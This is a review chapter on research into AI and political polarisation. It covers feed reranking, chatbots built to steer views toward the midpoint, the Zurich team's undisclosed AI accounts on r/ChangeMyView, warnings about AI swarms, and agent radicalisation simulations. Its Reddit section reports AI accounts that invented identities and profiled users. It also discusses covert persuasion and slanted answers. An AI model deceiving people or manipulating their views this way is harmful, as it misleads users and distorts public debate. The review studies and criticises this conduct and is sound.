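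Stray and colleagues argue that the reduction is sustainable because a platform could use such a ranking indefinitely. They also expect a larger effect if a platform used the ranking for everyone, because calmer users would share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach them. That is plausible, but a trial that changes the feeds of scattered individuals can't test it. A platform would not necessarily lose business, since the new rankings reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and increased time on X by about a third of a minute.

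The evidence for the effect is fairly thin. Affective polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, its result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change detectably. However, all five rankings moved affective polarisation in the same direction. The trial also ran through the election, which makes it less likely that the Facebook experiments failed only because they took place at the height of a campaign.

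### Feelings moved in some trials and policy views in another

Reordering posts by hostility changed how people felt about the other party, while X's own algorithm changed views on policy and current events but not those feelings. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities. That fits the X trial but doesn't explain why a week with fewer hostile posts affected feelings. The content of the posts may matter more than how firmly people hold each kind of attitude. Insults are about the other side's supporters, so seeing fewer insults mainly affects what people think of those supporters, while seeing more conservative posts about Ukraine mainly affects their views on Ukraine.

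A change in policy views can also divide people when their feelings stay the same. In the X trial, Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the conservative shift, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm moved the parties further apart on those issues, as the conservative summary of the Seattle strike did by persuading only conservatives.

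Piccardi and colleagues did not measure policy views, but they found no significant change in any of seven related attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, after correcting for the number of tests. The trials also don't show what would happen if a language model ranked posts by their position on a policy. This would be technically simple because the same extension could score posts on whether they favour the road charge instead of whether they are hostile. X's algorithm is only a rough guide to the likely effect, because it also adds posts from accounts people don't follow and shows them much less news.

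## Chatbots and mediators built to reduce disagreement

Reordering a feed can reduce hostility, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to reconsider a policy. A chatbot can, by arguing with each side separately. In the divided town, it could talk to opponents of the road charge about cleaner air and to supporters about the cost to low-paid drivers. Kalla's hidden chatbot pushed people toward the middle in this way for eight weeks, with almost no effect. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered trials, at the German economic research institute ZEW, of chatbots that openly argued for the middle.

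### Two trials of a chatbot that argued for the middle

In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4, but the sample otherwise matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants then had six minutes to talk with GPT-4o. For the treatment group, Walter instructed the model to bring people to 4 and gave it a list of fact-checked arguments for more and for less support. For the control group, the model was instructed to reinforce the view people already held.

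Walter registered three measures of polarisation in advance. The main one is a person's distance from the midpoint:

distance = |opinion − 4|

The first measure is the average distance of people's answers from the midpoint of the scale, which is 4, so someone at 1 and someone at 7 both score 3. Four people at 1, 3, 5 and 7 have an average distance of 2, and if the one at 7 moves to 5, the average falls to 1.5. The second measure is the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative, and the third compares the whole spread of answers in the treatment and control groups. The first two measures can move in opposite directions. If liberals support aid more than conservatives on average, and a liberal who opposes it moves from 2 to 4, the average distance from the midpoint falls but the gap between liberals and conservatives widens.

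In this trial, all three measures showed less polarisation. The average distance fell by 0.39 steps more in the treatment group than in the control group, an effect of about 0.42 SD. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed from 1.86 steps to 1.58 in the treatment group and barely changed in the control group. Walter's summary describes a reduction of about 20 percentage points, but 0.39 steps on a scale six steps wide is 6.5 points out of 100.

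Most people did not change their position. About 33% of the treatment group ended up closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. The average effect therefore comes from about a quarter of participants, who each moved roughly a step and a half.

Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to leave people more confident in their existing stance. This could have exaggerated the persuasive chatbot's effect by pushing the control group further from the midpoint, but only 7% of that group moved that way. A more balanced chat about Ukraine might still have moved some people toward the midpoint, which would make the persuasive chatbot's effect look smaller. The control group also provides a small test of reinforcement. Six minutes of agreement had little visible effect on people's positions, unlike the agreeable chatbots in Rathje's experiments, though a seven-step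 scale can miss small shifts.

About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the Ukraine question again, in a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study by a different researcher. The effect was still statistically significant, but *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes it as weaker by then.

The second trial, in August 2025, compared AI with older methods. More than 800 participants rated how much they agreed that the US should admit fewer immigrants. Some then talked to GPT-4o, and others to a participant with the opposite view, who would earn a $1 bonus for persuading them. The rest read a list of ten arguments, five for each side, which the AI and the human persuaders could also use. The table shows how each group changed. The last three columns are on scales from 0 to 100.

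| What participants did | Distance from midpoint (steps) | Warmth towards people who disagree | Belief that those people share their moral values | Understanding of the opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI | −0.14 | +2.5 | +2.9 | −2.7 |
| Talked to a paid persuader | −0.10 | −2.7 | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| Read the arguments | −0.24 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −3.8 |

The AI and the written arguments significantly reduced distance from the midpoint and the human persuaders did not, but the differences between the three groups were too small to rule out chance. The study also had no untreated group, and some movement towards the midpoint would probably have happened anyway. For example, someone who wavers between 4 and 5 took part only if they first answered 5, so a later answer of 4 counted as moderation.

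The list of arguments did at least as well as the AI, whereas in the large UK study a conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Walter found that AI conversations with more arguments moved participants less, and suggests that the extra arguments added little new information. But in the first trial the model was told to keep going until the participant was convinced, so it may have used the most arguments on the people who resisted most.

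### Closer views without greater tolerance

People's feelings changed less consistently than their opinions did. In the Ukraine trial, the persuasive chatbot did not detectably change how warmly participants felt towards people who disagreed with them, although participants said they understood those people better. In the immigration trial, the AI group became more likely to think that opponents shared their moral values, but when invited to share a $1 bonus with opponents, they gave no more than the other groups did.

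The paid persuaders show most clearly that people can move towards the midpoint without understanding the other side better or feeling warmer towards it. Their own views moved 0.12 steps towards the midpoint, perhaps because they had been arguing for it. But they said they understood the other side less than before, and they felt slightly colder towards it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar separation in two larger experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. One was about immigration and the other about how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting view in one of four ways:

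- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation that argued directly
- a six-turn conversation that only asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to change (a technique called motivational interviewing)

Participants moved about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100 further towards the opposing argument than people in the control groups, who read or chatted about board games. The first three methods worked about equally well. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no clear effect on views about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had expected it to be the strongest and the general message to be the weakest. The experiments could have detected differences of about 2 points, so any advantage from tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

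The researchers also measured "democratic reciprocity", defined as seeing people who disagree as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, it did not clearly increase under any of the four methods, even though most of them brought people closer to their opponents' position. On schools, it rose only after the two conversational methods. Argyle and colleagues suggest this was because the AI's arguments about schools often appealed to tolerance. If so, respect increased because the chatbot argued for it, not because the two sides had moved closer.

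People's feelings towards those who disagree with them may depend more on how a chatbot argues than on whether it persuades them. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), a chatbot argued against the most extreme political view of each of 1,035 Americans, who all knew they were talking to an AI. One version was firm and blunt, and the other acknowledged the person's views and asked questions. Both made opinions less extreme by almost the same amount (about 0.28 SD compared with a chat about firefighters), but people who talked to the second version came away warmer towards those who disagreed with them than people who talked to the blunt one.

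Part of that difference may be harm done by the blunt chatbot. In the first experiment, a third chatbot acknowledged people's views but did not practise the same active listening. Its effect on warmth was 0.55 SD better than the blunt chatbot's, but no better than that of the chat about firefighters. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder towards their opponents while making their opinions less extreme.

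Chatbots can also narrow the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that took the role of a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The gap, which averaged 47.5 points, shrank by 5.3 points when the chatbot played a member of the other party who agreed with them, mostly because they felt warmer towards that party. It shrank by 3.1 points when the chatbot played a member of their own party who disagreed with them, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party. Neither conversation detectably changed how extreme people's own positions were.

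These figures are relative to a chat with an agreeable member of one's own party, and that chat could have widened the gap. The effects on warmth had disappeared in a follow-up at least four weeks later. Walter's trial on Ukraine found an effect on opinions that was still present after about the same interval, but the two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that feelings fade faster than opinions.

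### Listening to an argument because it comes from AI

People may be more willing to hear an opposing argument if they think an AI wrote it. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) report four experiments with 2,116 people. In each, everyone read the same message opposing their own view, but the researchers told some that it came from an AI model and others that it came from a person or group. Participants thought the AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, even when the other source was an expert. In the two experiments that measured receptiveness, participants were also more receptive to the message when they thought it came from an AI.

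In the last experiment, on gun control, people who thought an AI had written the message rated the other side at 40.5 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 36.0 for those who thought it came from an advocacy group. Advocacy groups are openly partisan, so some of the difference may come from dislike of the group rather than trust in AI. The journal version, *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, calls the evidence on hostility "preliminary" in its abstract.

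*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports Lu's suggestion that social media companies could attribute balanced information to AI to make users less defensive about it. Tormala points out that people might be just as open to false information. Robb Willer, also at Stanford, ran separate experiments in which readers did not know who had written the messages. AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already agreed with them, so the same technology could push the two sides apart.

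Other research casts doubt on the advantage of an AI label. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* discusses the possibility that such a label helps because people don't worry about losing face in front of a computer. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that in an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, published by Tech Policy Press, another group of researchers write that their study found little evidence that the AI's identity made it persuasive. Lu and colleagues mainly measured willingness to listen, which might not lead to a change of mind.

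### Changing the conversation instead of the opinion

Some tools try to improve how people argue without telling them what to conclude. In a 2023 experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues paired people with opposing views on gun regulation in an online chat. Before a message was sent, a language model suggested politer or more understanding ways to phrase it, and the writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. The tool made conversations more civil and increased democratic reciprocity without changing people's views on policy. By contrast, in the 2025 experiments by Argyle and colleagues, views changed but respect mostly did not.

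The writer of a message controls this kind of AI editing, but the reader may not know about it. If a resident's neighbour replies "I can see why you're worried about the cost", the resident may feel better understood without knowing that a model supplied the sentence. The sentence may still express what the neighbour meant but was too annoyed to write. Rephrasing can also soften the claim along with the tone, as happened in some of the AI-edited news items described earlier.

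Later work has moved from rewording messages to training people. Walter reports that Braver Angels, an American citizens' movement, offers its members an AI tool for practising difficult political conversations with coaching. This avoids the problem of hidden authorship, because people use their own words in the real conversation.

An AI mediator works on a group's shared position instead of individual messages. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in these steps:

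1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose one.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the model revises it.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and groups often moved closer together. Unlike Walter's chatbot, the mediator has no target position, so a group's final position depends mainly on its members' views. Everyone also sees the same statement and can object to it. But a system designed to find statements with wide approval may produce vague ones. Both camps in the town could endorse "The council should make any road charge fair" and still disagree about whether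 to have one.

The more recent experiments by Hruschka and Appel and by Kim and colleagues give some support to the ideas behind these tools, but neither study tested a mediator or a rephrasing tool.

### Is it acceptable to steer people to the middle?

Walter's chatbot was only partly covert. Participants knew in advance that they would discuss politics with an AI, and in the Ukraine trial the model was instructed to make clear that it considered the moderate position best. But participants could not see the arguments it gave the other side. Its list for people who wanted less aid included "We don't pay all that much" and put US aid at about 0.35% of GDP. Its list for people who wanted more aid included "We pay a lot" and put the total at about $175 billion. Both figures had passed a fact-check, but participants from opposite sides who compared their conversations might well feel tricked.

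The human persuaders in the second trial were more covert, since Walter told them not to disclose their goal. Critics can object that a good purpose does not make this acceptable. Someone who doesn't know a chatbot is trying to moderate their views can't ask who chose that goal, or decide not to take part. The same method would also work for other goals, such as pushing everyone to 7, if an operator changed only the target and the arguments.

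Defenders can reply, as defenders of nudges do, that some framing is unavoidable, and that a lean towards moderation may do less harm than one towards a party or the user's existing views. Walter also argues that reducing polarisation is a public good, because extreme division makes compromise difficult. He suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress could offer depolarisation chatbots, which people could presumably choose to use. That would be easier to defend than building the same aim into a general assistant without telling anyone.

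The evidence also gives little practical reason for secrecy, since open persuasion has worked far better than Kalla's hidden chatbot did. In the immigration trial, a plain list of arguments for both sides did at least as well as a chatbot given a target. Disclosure could make a chatbot less persuasive if people listen to AI partly because they think it isn't trying to persuade them, as Lu and colleagues found. But that belief is false for a chatbot instructed to persuade, so secrecy would depend on people being mistaken.

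Whether the midpoint is neutral is a separate dispute. In the December 2025 version of his paper, Walter calls the centre of the scale a natural, neutral reference point. In a draft from September, he called his choice for the Ukraine trial "a debatable design choice" and justified it by saying that people tend to prefer the status quo and that the midpoint would have been the most popular answer if he had not excluded the people who chose it. Both reasons help to explain why many people are comfortable with the position, but neither shows that it is the best policy.

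The midpoint also depends on the scale's range and wording. A chatbot that aimed for the middle would argue for a £10 road charge if residents chose from a scale of £0 to £20, but for £5 if the scale stopped at £10. In the Ukraine trial, the midpoint was existing government policy, so a change in aid would have changed what counted as moderate. In the immigration trial, it was "In between", which is closer to being undecided than to supporting a particular compromise.

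On questions of fact, a position midway between two views can be wrong. Dubey, a researcher whose team tested a chatbot that set mainstream and alternative views side by side, told PsyPost that people found it refreshingly balanced. But Dubey also warned that this kind of balance risks creating a "false equivalence" on climate change, which scientists do not seriously dispute.

Some disagreement is also worth keeping. Hruschka and Appel note that polarisation can grow when marginalised groups demand equal power, and argue that depolarisation is not a reasonable goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise conflicts with a democratic constitution. A depolarising chatbot in the 1850s would have urged abolitionists to compromise with slaveholders. Even on ordinary issues, people with unpopular views sometimes notice problems the majority misses. If everyone in a town drifted to the middle,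 fewer people would object to a bad plan.

Defenders can limit these objections by choosing topics carefully. Hruschka and Appel selected issues such as the federal budget and energy policy, on which they thought less extreme views would make cooperation easier. Somebody still has to decide which issues qualify, and people with extreme views are likely to dispute the list. Defenders can also reply that hearing good counterarguments does not force anyone to accept them. Most people in the Ukraine trial kept their position, and in the immigration trial, those who said they had learned something new tended to move further. That is some evidence that the chatbot gave people reasons instead of just wearing them down, although it relies on self-reports.

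The objections to a midpoint apply less to tools that try to reduce hostility without changing opinions, but those tools can mislead people in other ways. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues thought the other party's members were about 11 points closer to them on the issue after talking to an agreeable chatbot playing one of those members. What a chatbot says while playing a Republican is not evidence of what Republicans believe. People often exaggerate how far away the other side is, so the conversation may have made some participants' beliefs more accurate, but it would also have made the other side seem closer to people who had judged the distance correctly. A chatbot could avoid this by giving people real survey results about the other party's views.

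## Undisclosed AI accounts in discussion groups

Most people in the depolarisation trials knew they were talking to an AI, but readers of a neighbourhood forum get no such warning. If a language model posts there under ordinary usernames, readers will take its comments for the views of neighbours, and several such accounts can make one view look more popular than it is. The best-documented case comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums.

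### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost 4 million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts reply to posts there without telling anyone. The researchers have not made their names public and described the results only in a short unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

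The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The generic kind drew only on the post. The personalised kind also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher read every reply before it appeared.

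| Who or what replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on past successes | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. According to the summary, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

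The accounts didn't disclose that they were AI, but they could hardly hide which views they were arguing against, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView asks for counterarguments. The experiment therefore tested open persuasion by undisclosed AI, so its results don't conflict with the tiny effect Kalla found for a chatbot that persuaded covertly.

### Why the delta rates are hard to interpret

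The comparison with ordinary users is the weakest part of the results. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human repliers, so the 3% comes from comments people chose to write on posts they picked themselves. Many of those comments may have been hasty, while each AI reply was chosen as the best of several drafts. The ranking against regular commenters partly addresses this problem but does not account for differences between the posts.

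The researchers also dropped more than half of their data. They replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others later disappeared from the forum. If the authors of the missing posts were harder to persuade, the published rates are too high. In the extreme case where none of them would have awarded a delta, the average AI rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. (This assumes three groups of equal size. The human rate might fall too if it covered posts that later disappeared.)

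A delta can also mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older debates on the forum, separates full reversals from partial changes and from concessions that the other person made a good point. The Zurich team did not survey posters before and after, so the 18% can't be converted into points on an opinion scale. The team also did not check whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

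The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is more trustworthy because it was randomised. The most intrusive part of the experiment, guessing an author's age, politics and ethnicity to tailor the reply, seems to have contributed very little. It raised the rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Tailoring also added little in the large UK study.

### How the university and Reddit reacted

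The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the community on 26 April. Their post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It also states that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

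The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but argued that the topic's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show how users respond to an account they believe is human. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

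The university gave the study's leader a formal warning. It initially defended publication, saying that the project gave important insights and the risks were minimal, but changed its position within days. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that a university spokesperson said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee. The committee plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before future experiments. Swissinfo reported concern that profiling users might have broken data protection law.

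Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company announced formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned all the accounts and improved its automated detection. Although users may not have suspected anything, Reddit had already removed about 20 of the accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators went public, which left 13 active.

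### Who the accounts claimed to be

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 AI comments by 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive in *How Far Did They Go?*, using a language model to label each comment for claims about identity and appeals to authority. A comment could receive several labels.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claimed an identity for its writer | 42.9% |
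| Referred to the identity of the user or of a group | 46.1% |
| Did at least one of these | 67.2% |
| Cited outside sources, such as research or laws | 74.8% |
| Cited personal experience | 64.7% |
| Cited what a wider group believes or expects | 15.5% |
| Cited an institution's authority | 6.5% |
| Claimed formal qualifications | 3.9% |

A language model has no job, childhood or nationality, so every correctly labelled claim in the first row was false. The row includes mild claims, such as working in tech, as well as the invented traumas that drew most of the press coverage. The second row probably overstates how often the accounts used a person's profile, since the paper's examples include comments that only mention teenagers or American tourists.

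The accounts relied much more on experience than on credentials. That makes sense on an anonymous forum, where nobody can check a medical degree but readers tend to accept a plausible story about a bad night in hospital. A fabricated experience is also harder to rebut than a fabricated statistic, because readers can't look it up.

Jaidka and Ahmed report that people on the forum appeal to authority much less often, and mostly cite experience when they do. But the human figures come from earlier studies of other threads, so some of the difference could reflect the topics or how researchers labelled the comments. The archive also doesn't record which kind of reply each comment belonged to, so nobody can tell from these labels whether a false identity made a comment more persuasive. The accounts might have earned nearly as many deltas without one.

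### How several accounts can make a view look common

A chatbot in a private conversation can supply arguments, but a group of undisclosed AI accounts can also change what readers think other people believe. Suppose 20 residents comment on a proposed road charge in a local forum, 8 for it and 12 against. Ten fake accounts then join in, all in favour. A reader counts 18 supporters among 30 commenters, so apparent support has risen from 40% to 60% although no resident has changed their mind. If four real opponents feel outnumbered and stop commenting, apparent support rises to 69%.

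Undisclosed AI accounts can affect opinion in the two ways described earlier for group discussion, by adding arguments for one side and by changing where the group seems to stand.

False agreement also misleads people who care only about evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a traffic charge in another town did or did not reduce traffic. Five visitors report that the streets are quieter, and each report is twice as likely if the charge worked. If the visitors are independent, each report doubles the odds that the charge worked, so the odds should rise to 32 to 1. If one operator wrote all five reports and would have done so whether or not the charge worked, the odds should stay at 1 to 1. A reader who believes the operator's five accounts are separate people will still arrive at 32 to 1, and that false belief is the only error in their reasoning.

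The effect on polarisation depends on where the accounts post and whom they pose as. In a forum that both camps read, accounts faking a majority would push everyone the same way. In forums that only one camp uses, accounts posing as unusually committed members could make each side think its own members' views had hardened, which would push the camps apart. Accounts posing as rude opponents might make the camps feel colder towards each other, as extra hostile posts did in the feed experiment on X.

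The Reddit experiment did not test any of this. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so a thread's author almost never met two of the AI accounts in the same discussion, and the results are evidence about the effect of one disguised persuader at a time.

### Warnings about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning about false consensus. Its 22 authors include the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa and David Rand, who worked on the election experiments described earlier. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond and need little human supervision. A swarm could vary its wording, which would make it harder to spot than older botnets, which mostly repeat the same message. It could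 also stay in a community for months and gradually shift the discussion.

Much of this is projection, and the paper calls its routes to democratic harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. It does document that language models can write persuasive text cheaply and that campaigns in several countries used AI-generated material in 2024. It doesn't report a swarm that both fits its full definition and has changed opinion in a real community.

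*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about African countries, distinguishes true swarms from automated botnets and from sets of invented personas that people still largely direct. By this distinction, the Reddit accounts were not a swarm, because researchers approved every comment and the accounts did not work towards a common position.

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large covert operation on Twitter, using people rather than AI. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human-run operations. AI does remove those limits on writing posts, but an operation whose posts reached few people wouldn't necessarily have done better with more of them. AI swarms would also have to reach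 more people, for example by winning acceptance in communities that people already read. This is possible, and the Reddit accounts did pass as ordinary members, but they posted in a forum whose users had asked for replies.

### Simulations with AI agents in place of people

Testing a swarm on real communities would raise the same ethical problems as the Reddit experiment, only worse. Some researchers therefore simulate swarms with AI agents, language models that act on their own and, in these simulations, play the users.

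Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, paired an "influencer" agent with a target agent for 30 turns of conversation. Each of the 3,309 targets played a persona based on one respondent's answers to a large American survey. The influencer tried to make one of the target's beliefs more extreme. In one condition it chose a belief that already mattered to the target, and in the other it chose one the target considered unimportant. Control conversations covered the same beliefs neutrally.

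The targets became more extreme in both conditions. They rated the belief as more important, felt warmer towards its supporters relative to its opponents, offered more time and money for it, and became more willing to go to war over it. The effects were larger for beliefs that already mattered, and they spread to related beliefs. However, the unimportant beliefs were ones like "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", so the comparison mixes whether the target already agreed with whether the subject was worth caring about. The larger effects therefore do not necessarily mean that reinforcement is more powerful than persuasion.

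*GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the other simulation, studied communities of 30 to 50 agents, modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An attacker gave a tenth of the agents arguments for the positions they already held. After five rounds of discussion, the variance of opinion across the community averaged 0.146, compared with 0.098 without the attack. An index of the separation between opposing camps averaged 0.213, compared with 0.130. Most of the increase came from agents the attacker had not targeted, and it largely vanished when those agents could not see what the targeted ones wrote. Targeting more agents did not reliably increase division, perhaps because it sometimes pushed most of the community into one camp.

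This is the outward push from the example of the divided town, started by three to five members and continued by the rest. But it happened among language models, and there are good reasons not to expect the same numbers from people. An agent reads everything it is shown, while people skim, get bored or leave. The agents also had no friends, newspapers or direct experience outside the discussion. And language models give way easily, as the chatbot did in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied.

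It is unclear whether the agents held beliefs that could become extreme. In the radicalisation study, some of the targets answered that they were neutral AI systems with no feelings, time or money, and rewording the question about war changed the results. Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents are not models of humans. The community simulation had no human participants, and its agents debated questions such as what an agent means when it says it "wants" something. Bu and colleagues add that every agent in a given run used the same model and memory system, unlike the users of a real platform.

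Both results matter more directly for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. If other agents on a forum shift an assistant's position, and the assistant then summarises the forum for its owner, the owner may receive a slanted summary without visiting the forum. Neither study tested whether the shift affects the summaries an owner receives.

### Covert accounts in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. US intelligence agencies had warned of covert online campaigns by Russia, Iran and others, which increasingly used AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that these efforts appeared minimal overall and did not surge around election day.

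The accounts mainly struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found three China-linked groups on X whose posts drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts in early October, with more than 1,000 bots to boost them, but it was targeting Israeli and French elections as well as the American one. OpenAI reported that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms.

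Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit comments, told CNA that an operation must first reach people, and that most small operations are likely to fail at this. They can reach more people if an influencer or politician shares their material. Having 1,000 bots share a post makes it look popular only to people who see the post. The same problem of exposure limits campaign chatbots, and producing text more cheaply does little to solve it.

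These findings cover only detected operations. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, cautioned that others may have gone unnoticed and might come to light much later. The known cases could also be unrepresentative, because accounts that post in bulk and mostly share each other's material are easier to find than a few that work slowly and behave like ordinary members. The small measured reach is good evidence that large, conspicuous networks attracted little attention in 2026, but weaker evidence about small ones.

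The forum example suggests that small networks would have the best chance in small groups. Ten fake accounts were enough to create a false majority among 20 residents, but it would take 100 to do the same among 200 commenters. Creating a false majority in a local group with a few dozen active members therefore takes far fewer accounts than in a national debate on X, and analysts looking for foreign networks are probably less likely to be watching the local group.

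## Why gradual influence is hard to detect, and how it can be measured

Fake accounts leave public traces, such as invented names and posts that they share among themselves. A chatbot that slants its answers slightly leaves only ordinary-looking text, most of it in private conversations. Suppose the resident's support for the road charge rises from 50 to 56 over a year of asking a chatbot about local transport. A councillor who opposes the charge then accuses the chatbot's maker of manipulating the town. The accusation combines four questions:

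- **Slant:** did the answers favour the charge?
- **Change:** did residents' views move?
- **Cause:** would their views have moved as far without the chatbot?
- **Intent:** did anybody want this to happen?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The Princeton audit found a lean in ChatGPT's answers but did not measure anyone's views, and Kalla built a slant into a chatbot and found hardly any change in views. Residents might also have grown more supportive of the charge because the buses improved. Even if the chatbot did change their views, its slant could have come from training without anyone planning it. Researchers can detect slant by examining the text and change by surveying people, but to establish cause they need a comparison with people who did not get the slanted answers. Establishing intent usually requires evidence about the designers, such as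 internal documents.

### Why each answer passes and the series still leans

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 38 techniques that can tilt an answer, such as leaving out context or holding one side's evidence to a higher standard, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They point out that each is defensible on its own and that the bias shows only when someone compares answers. In one example, they gave GPT-5.5 the same critical request about Christianity and about Islam. The model criticised Christianity at length but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and movements.

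Small leans are also hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between answers. Suppose the slant of a chatbot's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden lean shifts the average by 0.1. If the slants follow a bell curve, about 54% of answers fall on the favoured side instead of 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a reader would have to score about 785 answers, which would take more than two years at one question a day. The reader would also need to know what the average would be without the lean.

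In the earlier experiments with autocomplete, data analysis and agreeable chatbots, people's own accounts were a poor guide to the AI's bias or influence. To report a gradual change, someone would also have to remember what they thought a year ago. Researchers learn more by asking people for their opinion at the start of a study and again at the end than by asking whether it has changed.

An outside observer does not know how opinion would have moved without the AI. Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to estimate this, because the two groups probably differ in age, work and interest in politics. Also, if nearly everyone in a town uses the same assistant, the few who don't will still hear its arguments from their neighbours. Randomly assigning people to use the AI or not can provide a better comparison, but detecting small effects this way requires many participants.

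### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people each, one with a slanted chatbot and one without. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups' averages vary, with a standard error of √(2/n) when the difference is measured in SDs. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To meet both standards, the true effect d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

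n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 100 times as many people.

Measuring everyone's view at the start reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final answers comes from differences that already existed. If the starting and final answers have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the starting answers reduces the variance, and so the required sample, by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.8 reduces the required sample by 64%.

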